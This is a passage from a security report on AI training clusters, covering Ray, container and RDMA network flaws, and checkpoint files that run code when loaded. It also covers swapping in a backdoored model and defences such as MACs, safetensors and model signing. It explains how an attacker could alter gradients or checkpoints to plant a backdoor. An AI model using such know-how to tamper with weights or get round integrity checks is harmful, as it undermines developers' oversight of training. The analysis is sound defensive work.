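As of early December 2026, Ray turns on token authentication by default only for some clusters that run on a single machine. According to Ray's documentation, since version 2.59, released on 2 October 2026, a script that starts a new cluster on its own machine creates and uses a token automatically. A developer who starts a head node with a separate command gets authentication only if a token already exists. If there is no token, Ray starts the cluster without authentication and prints a warning.

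Version 2.61 is due to extend the default to every cluster, including those spread over many machines. The command that starts a head node will then fail if it finds no token, so a user who wants an open cluster will have to ask for one explicitly. At the end of November, the newest version on PyPI, the public index from which most Python users install software, was still 2.60.1. Older versions will remain in use for some time. Download statistics on pepy.tech's *ray* page show that 2.56.1 was the most downloaded version in the quarter before the autumn release of 2.60. It contains the fixes for both newer flaws but leaves authentication off.

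All users of a cluster share one token, which does not expire, and Ray sends it unencrypted unless the owner sets up encryption separately. The token keeps out strangers who find the dashboard, but it does not limit what a colleague can do, and because it is shared, it cannot identify who submitted a harmful job. For clusters on Kubernetes, Anyscale has announced role-based authentication and rules that restrict which machines may connect. These come closer to the separate permissions that would have hindered an insider at ByteDance.

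### Containers and the flaws in NVIDIA's toolkit

Many clusters run each job in a container, which packages a program with the software it needs and limits what it can see of the machine it runs on. Containers on the same machine share one operating-system kernel, the core program that controls the hardware, so they start faster than virtual machines but are less isolated. Isolation makes it harder for an attacker who controls one job to reach someone else's job on the same machine, but it doesn't protect files the attacker's job is meant to use. If a training job can write to the model's checkpoints, an attacker who controls that job can change them without escaping the container.

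Containers normally need help to use a GPU. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit provides it by connecting the GPU and its driver to each container as it starts. The toolkit needs high privileges on the host to do this, so a bug in it can give a container access to the host it was supposed to be isolated from.

NVIDIA disclosed such a mistake, CVE-2024-0132, in a security bulletin in September 2024. It affected version 1.16.1 and earlier of the toolkit in the default configuration, and NVIDIA rated its severity 9.0 out of 10. The toolkit checked something and used it a moment later, and it could change in between. To exploit this, an attacker had to get the cluster to start a container from an image, or template, that the attacker had prepared. The container could then gain access to the host's files. NVIDIA listed data tampering, code execution and information disclosure among the possible results.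 Version 1.16.2 fixed the mistake.

In February 2025 NVIDIA fixed CVE-2025-23359, a flaw closely related to the first, with the same requirement and a similar effect, in version 1.17.4. In July it disclosed CVE-2025-23266, which could let a malicious container image run code with elevated permissions on the host. That flaw affected versions up to 1.17.7 and was fixed in 1.17.8. Three serious flaws in less than a year suggest that a developer should not rely on containers alone to separate people who do not trust one another. Giving each group its own machines is safer but leaves more GPUs idle.

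Broad permissions can also stop a container from isolating workloads, even if the container software has no flaws. Oligo found one exposed cluster where the program that manages Ray on Kubernetes had administrator rights over the whole system. An attacker who took control of it could have reached other workloads through ordinary commands.

### How far this applies to private clusters

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, appear to use Ray. Oligo cites Anyscale's statement that OpenAI runs it in production, and Anyscale thanks an xAI employee for contributing to the software that runs Ray on Kubernetes. These statements do not show which version of Ray the companies run, whether they use it for their largest training runs or what protections they have added. Oligo does not name a frontier developer as a victim in either of its reports.

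The number of exposed servers provides almost no information about these companies. Scanners count machines they can reach from the public internet, and many of those belong to start-ups and research laboratories. A large developer has a security team and strong reasons to keep a training cluster off the internet. But size alone doesn't guarantee that a cluster is secure. One cluster that Lumelsky and Elbaz found in 2025 had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. Miners were running about 60 per cent of it at full capacity.

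Ray's design is the same on private clusters, at least where the owner has not added further controls. Saglam writes that every host and service inside the boundary is "in effect, authorized to submit work". Strangers can therefore submit work to an internet-facing cluster, while a private one accepts it from any employee with network access, an attacker who has taken over one employee's laptop, and any AI agent that can run commands on a machine inside the boundary. An attacker may need far more effort to enter a private network, but once inside could have much the same powers as the miners.

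An intruder who tampers with a model may also be harder to notice than the miners in these campaigns. Mining uses a lot of computing power for as long as it continues, and miners have to communicate with an outside server to be paid. Changing a line in a training script or a value in a checkpoint takes almost no computing power and may require no further contact with the attacker. A developer that looks only for busy processors and unusual network traffic could miss the change.

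## The network and software that carry gradients

An attacker who cannot reach the training scripts or checkpoint files might still alter the weights through the network, because gradients cross it at every step. Laboratory experiments published since 2021 show that the fast networks in training clusters often cannot verify who sent a message, and that someone who controls one machine can sometimes write into another machine's memory. The experiments used storage systems and other general applications, and no such attack on a training run appears to have been publicly reported. Newer chips and network cards can protect this traffic with modest overhead, but the owner usually has to turn the protection on.

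### The links between chips

GPUs in the same server, or in some newer systems the same rack, exchange numbers over NVLink, NVIDIA's own connection. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (Zhu, Dhakal and colleagues, 2025) lists its speed as up to 900 gigabytes per second for each H100 GPU and 1.8 terabytes per second for the newer B200. Traffic between servers goes through network cards, which are slower. BlueField-3, an NVIDIA card with its own processors, handles up to 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second.

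Servers in a training cluster usually communicate over InfiniBand, which comes from scientific supercomputing and needs its own switches, or RDMA over Converged Ethernet (RoCE), which sends much the same messages over ordinary Ethernet equipment. Both use remote direct memory access (RDMA). On a conventional network, the receiving machine's operating system handles each message before a program can use it. With RDMA, the network card writes the data straight into memory that the program has set aside. This saves time and frees the processor for other work, but the operating system can no longer inspect, block or record what arrives.

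The network card can also write directly into a GPU's memory, a feature NVIDIA calls GPUDirect RDMA. Gradient data from another server then reaches the GPU without passing through the receiving server's main memory, so any check on the sender or the data has to happen in the network card, the switch or the GPU.

### What the card checks

Two programs that use RDMA first set up a connection. The network card at each end creates a numbered queue pair, which consists of a list of messages to send and a list of places to put incoming ones. To let other programs use part of its memory, a program registers that region with the card. The card issues a memory key for the region, called an rkey, and the program passes the rkey to its partner.

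*Bedrock*, by Xing, Hsu and colleagues, describes how a network card handles a request to write to memory. The card checks that the queue pair exists, that the rkey is valid for the memory region, and that the address lies inside that region. It also compares the packet's sequence number with the next expected number to detect missing or repeated packets. If every check passes, the card writes the data. Otherwise, it drops the packet without notifying the program.

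Standard RDMA sends all of these values unencrypted. The rkey works like a password, but anyone who can see the traffic can read it. The sequence number has 24 bits, or about 16.8 million possible values, which is enough to keep packets in order but too few to stop an attacker who can try many values quickly.

Each packet also carries a checksum. The table shows a much simpler version, in which the checksum is the sum of the numbers sent.

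| | Numbers received | Checksum received | Sum the receiver calculates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct message | 2, 4, 1, 3 | 10 | 10 | Accepted |
| Accidental error | 2, 4, 1, 7 | 10 | 14 | Rejected |
| Deliberate forgery | 2, 4, 1, 7 | 14 | 14 | Accepted |

If electrical noise changes a 3 to a 7, the checksum no longer matches the data and the receiver detects the error. But someone who changes the number deliberately can recalculate the checksum to match. RDMA uses a more complicated formula that catches far more accidental errors than a simple checksum does. That formula is public, so an attacker can still recalculate the checksum.

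A message authentication code lets the receiver detect tampering. It is a short tag calculated from the data and a secret key that only the sender and receiver hold. Without the key, an attacker cannot work out the right tag for altered data. Standard RDMA packets have no such tag.

### ReDMArk

*ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, 2021) tested whether RDMA's built-in checks would stop a deliberate attacker. It studied the design of InfiniBand-type networks and how network cards on sale behave. *sRDMA* (Taranov, 2021), a talk about a proposed defence, counts ten vulnerabilities, six working attacks and eight proposed remedies in the study. The results depend heavily on the access the attacker starts with.

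| Attacker's position | Access assumed | What the attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user of another machine | Permission to open RDMA connections to the same server | Reach other users' memory if the application does not separate them; slow or block their traffic |
| Administrator of another machine | The ability to send forged packets | Insert data into someone else's connection, or break the connection |
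| Inside the network | Control of a link or switch | Read and alter passing traffic |
| Inside the victim's machine | Malicious code already running there | Copy memory to another machine without leaving the usual records |

The finding on unauthorised memory access matters most for integrity. An rkey stops one user from accessing another's memory region only if it is hard to guess. Rothenberger and colleagues found that the cards they examined generated rkeys and queue pair numbers predictably. Many open-source RDMA programs also used weak initial sequence numbers, and an attacker could try every possible sequence number in less than half a minute.

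The applications made matters worse. RDMA lets a program sort its connections into protection domains, and a connection can use only the memory regions in its own domain. Many of the open-source systems in the study put everyone in a single domain, so only an rkey separated one user's data from another's. Xing and colleagues later found that none of 13 publicly available systems used memory windows, a feature that can tie a piece of memory to a single connection. Application developers could adopt both protections on current cards.

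An attacker with an ordinary user's access can do little to a training job, because the job's workers normally connect only to one another. An administrator with full control of one machine in the run is more worrying. They can already alter the gradients that machine's GPUs send, and all-reduce will spread the error to every other chip. ReDMArk shows that they may also be able to interfere with connections between machines they do not control. A developer investigating a bad gradient could then look for the cause on the wrong machine.

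RDMA also makes such an investigation harder. A server normally keeps logs of who connected and what they did, but a write that bypasses the processor does not appear in them. The login records that helped ByteDance's engineers would show who had used a machine, but not the writes that arrived from other machines.

A year later, *NeVerMore* (Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) reduced the access an attacker needs. ReDMArk's packet injection required administrator rights and worked on RoCE but not on InfiniBand. The new attack worked on both and needed only an ordinary account, if the attacker and the victim shared a network card. It also worked when IPsec, a standard form of network encryption, protected the connection. IPsec holds a key for each pair of machines, so the card encrypted the attacker's packets along with everyone else's. The receiver could confirm which machine had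 sent a packet but not which user.

NeVerMore demonstrated its attacks on remote storage, where an ordinary user could read and change data on a disk without permission. The paper says shared machines of this kind are common in private clusters. A very large training run usually fills whole servers, so strangers are unlikely to share a network card with it. Colleagues with accounts on the same machines, as at ByteDance, are a more realistic concern. The paper proposes that storage software authenticate each request itself, so that the receiver could tell users apart even if the network could not.

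### Defences and their costs

A program could encrypt its own messages before sending them, but the receiving machine's processor would then have to decrypt them, and RDMA is meant to keep the processor out of the exchange. Heer, Ramhorst and colleagues (2026), in *RoCE BALBOA*, tried encryption on a 16-core server processor and found that it could keep up with only a small fraction of a 100-gigabit link. Most proposed defences therefore do the work in the network card or the switch.

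sRDMA, the defence Taranov presented, adds a message authentication code to RDMA. The two programs install a secret key for their connection, and the network cards use it to create and check a tag on each packet. An altered packet fails the check. Because every connection has its own key, this also addresses the weakness that NeVerMore found in IPsec, which uses the same protection for all traffic between two machines.

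The design also stops replayed packets, which are genuine packets that an attacker records and sends again. A tag alone does not prevent this, because the old tag is still correct. Ordinary RDMA offers little protection because its 24-bit sequence numbers repeat about every 80 milliseconds on a card sending 200 million packets per second. sRDMA uses a 64-bit counter, which would take about 2,900 years to repeat at that rate. The implementation uses a programmable card, and buyers of standard cards do not get it automatically.

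Bedrock, by Xing and colleagues, relies on the switch instead of encryption. The switch stores which machine is plugged into each of its ports. If a packet lists machine A as its source but enters through machine B's port, the switch drops it. To distinguish users on the same machine, Bedrock adds a small monitoring program to the operating system that records which connections belong to each user's programs. The switch can also limit memory access and keep a log of requests, which restores some of the records that RDMA removes.

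Bedrock detected and blocked the ReDMArk attacks it was tested against. It assumes that the network and the servers' operating systems are trustworthy. An attacker who controls a switch could turn the defence off, and Bedrock does not hide data from someone intercepting traffic on a cable.

Google has used encrypted remote memory access in production for years. *1RMA* (Singhvi, Akella and colleagues, 2020) describes a network card built for Google's data centres that encrypts at the full speed of its link. In 2022 Google published PSP, a protocol for encrypting data centre traffic in network cards. With PSP, a card can calculate the key for each incoming connection from one master key, so it does not have to store a key for every connection, which would be difficult with millions of them.

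Presenters at Coseners (2026), a networking workshop, objected that PSP and IPsec lack the guarantees of TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic from one application to another. They were promoting a competing design, but NeVerMore's results against IPsec give some support to their concern about where protection begins and ends.

Some defences hide data without proving that it is unaltered. Heer and colleagues added counter-mode encryption to a network card built from a reprogrammable chip. On its own, counter mode produces no authentication tag, so the receiver cannot tell whether someone has changed the encrypted data. Bångsbo, Hersi and colleagues (2026), in *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers*, put encryption in a switch and explicitly left tampering and replay out of their study. Their design would help keep a model secret but do little to protect its integrity.

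The measured costs vary widely, mostly according to whether the hardware was designed for the job.

| Defence | Where it runs | Forged packets | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| sRDMA | Programmable network card | Rejects them | 16 extra bytes per packet, against 32 for IPsec |
| Bedrock | Programmable switch | Rejects those with a false origin | In a standard benchmark, requests took 3.2% longer and throughput fell by 1.0% |
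| Heer and colleagues | Reprogrammable network card | Not detected by the encryption | 44 nanoseconds of delay at a full 100 gigabits per second |
| Bångsbo and colleagues | Programmable switch | Outside the study | Speed limited to 1.9 gigabits per second |

The switch that Bångsbo and colleagues used had no encryption circuits, so each packet had to pass through it ten times for every 16 bytes of data. Without encryption, the same equipment carried 37.2 gigabits per second of RDMA traffic. Such a large loss of throughput would be unacceptable in a training cluster. Intel also began phasing out this type of switch, which Bedrock uses too, in 2025, so its future is uncertain.

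These defences can verify that a gradient came from a particular machine and arrived unchanged, but none can verify that it is correct. A worker with a valid key can still send a wrong value, which is the central difficulty when participants in shared training do not trust one another.

### Slowing a run without altering it

An attacker can also damage training by making the network too slow to use. Kim, Park and Kim (2025) tested this in *Noisy Neighbor* on BlueField-3 cards in two servers. Several containers shared each card, each with its own virtual portion. The attacker's container made heavy use of parts of the card that the containers still shared, such as the small memory that tracks connections. It did this without forging packets or breaking any rule of the RDMA protocol.

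The victim's bandwidth fell from 26.61 to 1.64 gigabits per second, a reported loss of 93.9 per cent. In another test, three victims sharing a card each lost more than 90 per cent of their bandwidth within 40 seconds. Delays rose by a factor of up to 1,117. The attacker's traffic stayed below 5 gigabits per second, so a monitor that flagged only the heaviest network user could have missed it.

The experiment assumed that the attacker already had one container on the victim's machine and another elsewhere. It was also small, using two servers with desktop processors that ran benchmark programs rather than a training job. But the basic problem was already known, as ReDMArk had found that one or two machines could cut other users' reading speed to between an eighth and a tenth of normal.

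The attack affects availability. It delayed the victim's data but did not corrupt it, so it would not put a backdoor into a model. It could still be effective sabotage, because chips wait for one another during all-reduce and a single slow card can hold up a whole group. Kim and colleagues propose a system that would measure each container's use of the card and slow down any that used too much, but they have not built it. A developer can avoid the problem now by giving a training job sole use of its network cards, though this leaves some capacity idle.

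### What current links protect

NVLink on the H100 does not encrypt data between GPUs, even in NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, which encrypts other traffic to and from the chip. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) attributes this to concerns about performance. Someone who could tap the links or the switches that join them might be able to read or alter the data. Doing so would usually require control of the server's hardware, so the missing encryption matters more to a customer who distrusts the data centre than to a developer worried about a stolen password.

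The Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, adds NVLink encryption. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) measured it on four B200s. All-reduce ran at 185 gigabytes per second with confidential computing off and 156 with it on. The paper gives the loss as 10 per cent, but its figures imply about 16 per cent. Small writes between GPUs slowed more, with about four times the usual delay. This particularly affects mixture-of-experts models, which create many small transfers by sending each token to a few specialised parts of the model.

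The effect on a whole run depends on how much of each step the chips spend waiting for one another. If all-reduce takes up a fifth of a step, a fall from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second makes the step about 4 per cent longer. This is far less than the slowdown Lee and colleagues measured, although the two studies used different workloads. It is closer to a rough forecast in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take about 3 per cent of the chip's computing power. The argument that encryption is too slow for training is therefore weaker on new hardware than on old.

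InfiniBand relies mainly on central control. NVIDIA explains that a program called the subnet manager configures every card and switch, which prevents a machine from changing its own place in the network. The subnet manager also uses keys to isolate groups of machines from one another, which helps most when the owner puts each training job in its own group. These keys do not encrypt the data or create an authentication tag for it. The IPsec feature that NVIDIA's cards gained in 2020 was for RoCE and did not cover native InfiniBand.

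Ethernet offers more choices. Besides IPsec and PSP, some cards support MACsec, which encrypts and authenticates traffic between neighbouring devices. A presentation at NetDev, a conference on Linux networking, describes how to give containers RDMA connections that the card encrypts with MACsec. Because MACsec protects each cable separately, a switch decrypts the data before sending it on. MACsec therefore protects against someone who taps a cable but not against someone who has taken over a switch.

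An advertised feature may also be hard to use. Heer and colleagues wanted to compare their design with BlueField-3's built-in IPsec acceleration, but they could not build the software required by the official instructions. When they asked for help on NVIDIA's developer forum, they were only referred to paid support. Experienced networking researchers had this trouble with a single test system, so a company should not assume that a cluster of these cards encrypts its traffic.

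Ultra Ethernet is a newer standard for AI and scientific clusters from a consortium that includes AMD, Meta and Microsoft. Its first full specification, published in June 2025, defines an optional security layer with encryption and authentication. This is a better starting point than RDMA had, because engineers designed the protection along with the protocol. A cluster benefits only if its network cards include the layer and its owner uses it.

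### How the workers find one another

Before the chips can exchange gradients, the training software has to form them into a group. In PyTorch, the launcher gives each process the total number of workers, its own worker number, and the address of a small shared database called the store. The processes connect to the store to exchange the information they need to start.

If the job uses NCCL, worker 0 gets an identifier for the new group from NCCL and puts it in the store. The other workers read it and use it to contact one another. NCCL then detects which links join the chips, chooses a communication pattern such as a ring, and opens the connections. If the connections use RDMA, the workers exchange their queue pair numbers and rkeys at this stage. Gradients then travel over these connections, not through the store.

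Even strong protection for gradients is of little use if an outsider can interfere during start-up, while the workers are agreeing on whom to trust. Both PyTorch and NCCL leave the security of this stage to whoever runs the network. The group identifier lets workers in the same job find each other, but it does not authenticate them.

An owner can reduce the risk by giving each job its own network segment and using a firewall to block other machines from the job's ports. These measures fit the suppliers' assumption of a trusted network better than a single firewall around the whole cluster does.

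### Two flaws in start-up and transfer software

The assumption can fail in software built around these libraries. One publicly recorded example is CVE-2024-10190, a vulnerability in Horovod, an open-source framework, originally from Uber, that spreads training across many GPUs. The flaw is in Horovod's elastic mode, which lets workers join or leave during a run. The service that coordinates the workers accepted data from the network and turned it back into Python objects without checking who had sent it. Python's usual format for stored objects can contain instructions, so loading an object from an unknown sender can run that sender's code.

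vLLM is open-source software for serving finished models to users. While a model writes an answer, it keeps intermediate results in a store called the KV cache so that it does not have to calculate them again. Some installations use one group of machines to read the prompt and another to write the answer, and they have to send the cache from one to the other. CVE-2025-47277 affects a vLLM component, PyNcclPipe, that uses NCCL for this transfer.

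| Vulnerability | Affected part | Used for | Access needed | Effect | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-10190 | Elastic coordination service in Horovod up to 0.28.1 | Training | Network access to the service; no account | Run code on the machine hosting the service | No newer release existed when the record appeared in March 2025; restrict access to the service |
| CVE-2025-47277 | PyNcclPipe in vLLM 0.6.5 to 0.8.4, with the older V0 engine | Serving | Network access to the transfer service; no account | Run code on the serving machine | Version 0.8.5 |

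The Horovod flaw is the more direct threat to a model's weights, because it exposes a machine used in training. How much this matters in practice depends on how many developers still use Horovod's elastic mode, and the record contains no evidence that anyone has attacked a large run through the flaw. The vLLM flaw affects a model after training. An attacker could interfere with the answers a compromised server gives users, but this would not change the developer's original weights.

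Although the vLLM component is named after NCCL, the problem lay in control messages that travelled through PyTorch's store alongside the NCCL transfer. vLLM's developers let the owner specify a private network address and expected the service to listen only there. PyTorch's store instead listened on every network the machine belonged to, which PyTorch's developers regard as intended behaviour. vLLM 0.8.5 works around this by restricting the service to the chosen address.

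The case resembles the dispute over Ray. PyTorch's developers had documented that the network must be private, and vLLM's developers had told users to secure it. A user could follow the setting's apparent meaning and still expose the service, because PyTorch and vLLM treated the same address differently. A cluster owner can catch such mistakes by checking which ports are open on the running machines rather than relying on the configuration file.

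Neither vulnerability is in NCCL's own code. The number of CVEs registered against NCCL is a poor measure of its safety, because a flaw is counted only if someone reports it and the CVE programme publishes it under NCCL's name. Even if no CVEs were registered, outside researchers might not have examined the code thoroughly, and NVIDIA might have fixed security-related bugs in ordinary updates.

Many of the weaknesses that affect NCCL would not be listed under its name. ReDMArk's findings concern network cards and the RDMA standard. NCCL's lack of encryption is a documented design choice, and the CVE programme accepted a similar defence from Ray's developers when it rejected CVE-2025-34351. A scan of a cluster for known CVEs could therefore find no problems with NCCL even though gradients cross the network without encryption or authentication.

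## Checkpoint files and the storage that holds them

Network encryption and authentication protect gradients only in transit. Someone who can change the checkpoints in shared storage can alter the model without tampering with network traffic. In the closest public case, Tian's former colleagues alleged that he altered a model file at ByteDance. Developers can detect such changes with hashes and digital signatures, which take little computing time even for a very large model.

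### What a checkpoint contains

To resume training exactly, a run has to save everything that changes from one step to the next. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) counts 14 bytes for each weight in a common arrangement. The chips calculate with a 16-bit copy of the weight, which takes two bytes. The optimiser keeps a more precise 32-bit copy and running averages of past gradients and of their squares, at four bytes each. For a model with 405 billion weights, this comes to about 5.7 terabytes, seven times the size of the 16-bit weights alone.

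Leaving the optimiser state out of a checkpoint saves space, but according to *LLMTailor* (2026) it can cause large spikes or noisy updates when training resumes. Wrong values in the optimiser state would also affect the model, so an integrity check that covers only the weights is incomplete.

A checkpoint usually consists of many files. Each chip saves the part of the model and optimiser that it holds, and the cluster copies these pieces, called shards, to remote storage. Some systems also keep recent copies in the servers' own memory, which is faster to read. In the design by Han and colleagues, each server keeps frequent small updates in its memory and sends a copy to a neighbouring server, while full checkpoints go to remote storage less often. After a failure, the software restores the run from the fastest surviving copy. In such a system, checking the files in remote storage would not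 detect a change to the copies in memory.

Large runs reload checkpoints often. Han and colleagues cite 466 interruptions in 54 days of Meta's Llama 3 training, or about one every three hours. Of these, 419 were unexpected failures. Saving takes time, so developers do not save after every step. *BitSnap* (2025) gives a typical interval of a few hundred steps.

If someone changes a checkpoint before a restart, every chip that needs the altered part loads it. As with an altered gradient, comparing the chips' copies of the model doesn't reveal the change. The next checkpoint also includes its effects, so a team that deletes old checkpoints to save space may have no clean copy left by the time it notices.

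Later training may partly repair the damage from a tampered checkpoint. If a change to the weights makes the model worse at predicting the training text, the gradients will tend to reverse it. But they would do little to remove a backdoor whose trigger hardly ever appears in that text.

### Files that run code when loaded

A changed checkpoint may contain hidden code that runs when a program loads the file, or it may load normally but hold the wrong weights. A safer file format can prevent the hidden code from running, but it doesn't ensure that the weights are right.

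The risk of hidden instructions comes mainly from pickle, Python's usual format for stored objects, which was also involved in the Horovod flaw. Because a Python object can be almost anything, from a list of numbers to a whole model with its settings, a pickle file contains steps for rebuilding the object. A step can import a function and run it, and the standard loader does not restrict which functions a file may use. Python's official *pickle* documentation warns that a malicious file can run any code during loading and advises users to load only data they trust.

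This weakness lets code hidden in a checkpoint file run with the rights of the job that loads it. Someone who can write to a cluster's shared storage but cannot log in to the training machines could therefore take control of a process there.

PyTorch saves and loads files with pickle by default, according to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*. To reduce the risk of attacks through code hidden in checkpoints, its developers added a restricted loader, which accepts only the functions needed to rebuild weights and a few other simple objects. They made it the default in version 2.6. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change*, which announced the new default, cites the ByteDance case as an example of such an attack. It presents the accusations as fact, although Tian disputes most of them.

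The restricted loader also had a serious flaw, CVE-2025-32434, which let a malicious file run code even when users had turned the restriction on. OSV's *PyTorch* (2025) credits the researcher Ji'an Zhou with discovering it. Tenable's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10 on the newest version of the scoring system and 9.8 on the previous one.

Zhou later found another flaw in the same loader, CVE-2026-24747. A malicious checkpoint could corrupt the program's memory and potentially run code, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* (2026). Developers should therefore treat the restricted loader as an extra layer of protection and still control where their checkpoint files come from.

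### The flaws in Megatron-LM and NeMo

Training frameworks built on PyTorch have their own code for loading checkpoints. In 2025 and 2026, NVIDIA repeatedly fixed flaws in Megatron-LM, its library for training large language models, and NeMo, its broader framework for building language and speech models.

*Nvidia Product Security Update Advisory*, from the South Korean security company AhnLab, covers two flaws from June 2025 that let malicious files inject code into Megatron-LM. They affected version 0.12.0 and earlier, and NVIDIA fixed them in 0.12.1. In August NVIDIA fixed more code-injection flaws with Megatron-LM 0.12.2. It also released NeMo 2.3.2, which fixed two flaws, one of them in how NeMo loads model files in its own format, according to AhnLab's *NVIDIA Family Security Update Advisory*.

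A fix can appear months before the public record of the flaw. Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2025) lists Megatron-LM 0.14.0 as the corrected version in November 2025, but the register did not publish CVE-2026-24149, one of the flaws it fixed, until February 2026. Until then, a scanner that searched only for published CVEs could not have warned an owner about it. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Megatron-LM load_base_checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) places the flaw in the code that reads checkpoints.

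NVIDIA disclosed a larger group of flaws on 24 March 2026. One, CVE-2026-24150, let an attacker run code by persuading a user to load a malicious file into Megatron-LM. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24150* (2026) lists data tampering and increased privileges among the possible effects, and includes a CISA assessment that recorded no exploitation at the time. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24152* (2026), an entry in a Spanish government database, describes a second flaw in almost the same words.

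NeMo had the same kind of problem. NVIDIA fixed one flaw in version 2.6.1, as recorded in Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-33241* (2026). A month later, GitLab's *CVE-2026-24157* (2026) described a similar flaw that allowed code execution through checkpoint loading. Another flaw followed in June, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24228* (2026).

The most severe of the March flaws was in Apex, an NVIDIA library that speeds up training in PyTorch. BeyondMachines' *NVIDIA Patches Multiple Flaws Including Critical RCE Vulnerability in Apex AI Optimization* notes that the flaw affected only systems running PyTorch older than 2.6.

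| Vulnerability | Affected part | Severity out of 10 | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-32434 | PyTorch's restricted loader, up to 2.5.1 | 9.3 | 2.6.0 |
| CVE-2026-24747 | PyTorch's restricted loader, before 2.10.0 | 8.8 | 2.10.0 |
| CVE-2026-24149 | Checkpoint loading in Megatron-LM before 0.14.0 | 7.8 | 0.14.0 |
| CVE-2026-24150 and CVE-2026-24152 | Checkpoint loading in Megatron-LM before 0.15.3 | 7.8 each | 0.15.3 |
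| CVE-2026-24157 | Checkpoint loading in NeMo, listed by AhnLab as 2.6.2 and earlier | High | A version after 2.6.2 |
| CVE-2026-24228 | Rebuilding of stored objects in NeMo before 2.7.3 | 7.8 | 2.7.3 |
| CVE-2025-33244 | Rebuilding of stored objects in Apex with PyTorch before 2.6 | 9.0 | Updated Apex with PyTorch 2.6 or later |

To exploit any of these flaws, an attacker must get the software to load data the attacker has prepared. The attacker's code can then run with the permissions of the program that loaded the data. A developer that loads only checkpoints from its own cluster is exposed if someone can alter those files. A team that starts from a downloaded model also depends on the model's publisher and the site that hosts it.

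Users of a shared cluster may also install their own versions of a framework, so the operator cannot always update them centrally. Singapore's National Supercomputing Centre (NSCC), in its *Security Notice*, asked users to upgrade to NeMo 2.4.0 themselves by 8 October 2025. NVIDIA had published its bulletin in August on the high-severity flaws fixed in that version.

### What safetensors prevents

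Safetensors is a file format without pickle's rebuilding steps. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), each file consists of a header of at most 100 megabytes, which lists the name, type and position of each block of numbers, and then the numbers. The loader reads the header and copies the numbers into memory. Because the file gives the loader no instructions to carry out, a malicious file cannot run code unless the loader has a bug.

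Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI paid for an outside audit of the safetensors format in 2023. The auditors found no critical flaw that led to code execution, according to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*. The audit itself, Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), lists ten findings, none of high severity. One was that the loader would accept a file even if someone had added extra data to it. The format's rules now forbid unused space in the data section, which closes this gap.

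Safetensors has become the default format for sharing models on Hugging Face, but pickle remains common. *DITTO* (2026) found pickle files in 929 of 10,023 recent and popular Hugging Face repositories, or 9.3 per cent. *PickleBall* (2025) reports that models available only as pickle files are downloaded more than 400 million times a month. Two malicious models built for the same study got past two leading scanners, so scanning downloaded files is an imperfect substitute for a safer format.

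These figures describe published models. A training checkpoint also contains the optimiser's state, and developers may save it in PyTorch's default pickle-based format even if they later publish the weights as safetensors. In April 2026, Hugging Face was working with PyTorch's developers so that PyTorch itself could use safetensors to save models.

Even a perfect safetensors loader cannot verify that the weights are the ones that training produced. According to the format's documentation on docs.rs, the loader does not check the values, which may include infinity or "not a number" (the result of an invalid calculation). A simple test would catch those two, but not an ordinary-looking number that someone had changed from 0.2 to 0.3.

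### Swapping one model for another

Someone who can write to storage can also replace the entire model with a poisoned one, an attack that worries Banerjee and Aarne. The attacker then does not need to work out which of the real model's weights to change.

After a restart, the loss should continue from roughly where it stopped. A badly matched replacement checkpoint would make the loss jump, or would fail to load if its parts had different sizes. But a copy of the real model that someone had retrained slightly to add a backdoor could have nearly the same loss, so a team that looks only at the loss curve might not notice it.

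Swaps can also happen after training. Mihai Maruseac, who leads work on AI at the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), points out on its podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) that several accounts on Hugging Face offer models called Llama. One belongs to Meta, while others belong to security researchers who want to show that a familiar name does not make a model safe. He argues that users need a way to check where a model file came from, because they cannot find malicious behaviour by reading billions of weights.

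### Hashes and signatures

A hash can provide part of that check. The weights change at every training step, but a saved checkpoint should not change before a restart loads it. If the software computes a hash when it saves the checkpoint and again when it loads it, and the two hashes differ, something has altered the file.

An attacker who can replace both the checkpoint and its stored hash would defeat this check. A digital signature prevents that. The signer produces the signature from the hash using a private key that only they hold, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key. An attacker without the private key cannot produce a valid signature for the altered file.

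*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard method for signing models. The signing program lists all the files in a model, with a hash of each, and signs the list. It stores the signature in a separate file, so the model does not change. The method works with any file format, and one signature can cover weights, settings and datasets together. This would suit checkpoints, because a single signature could cover thousands of shards, and checking it would reveal whether any had been replaced.

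The signer can use a company's existing keys or Sigstore, an open-source service that issues a certificate valid just long enough to sign one model. The certificate links the signature to a developer or an automated training job. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* also describes a public log of signing events. If a company monitors the log, it could detect an insider signing a model in its name without permission.

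NVIDIA has used the OpenSSF method since March 2025 for all the models it publishes in NGC, its online catalogue. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* explains that the company signs each version just before publication. A customer can download the model, the signature and NVIDIA's certificate, then check that the files are exactly those NVIDIA signed. The signature therefore protects the model from publication onwards, but it can't reveal tampering during training, which would have happened before NVIDIA signed the files.

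### The cost of hashing a trillion weights

Hashing every checkpoint sounds expensive, but a rough calculation suggests otherwise. For a model with one trillion weights at 14 bytes each, and a processor core that hashes one gigabyte a second, the numbers are:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the checkpoint | 1 trillion × 14 bytes | 14 terabytes |
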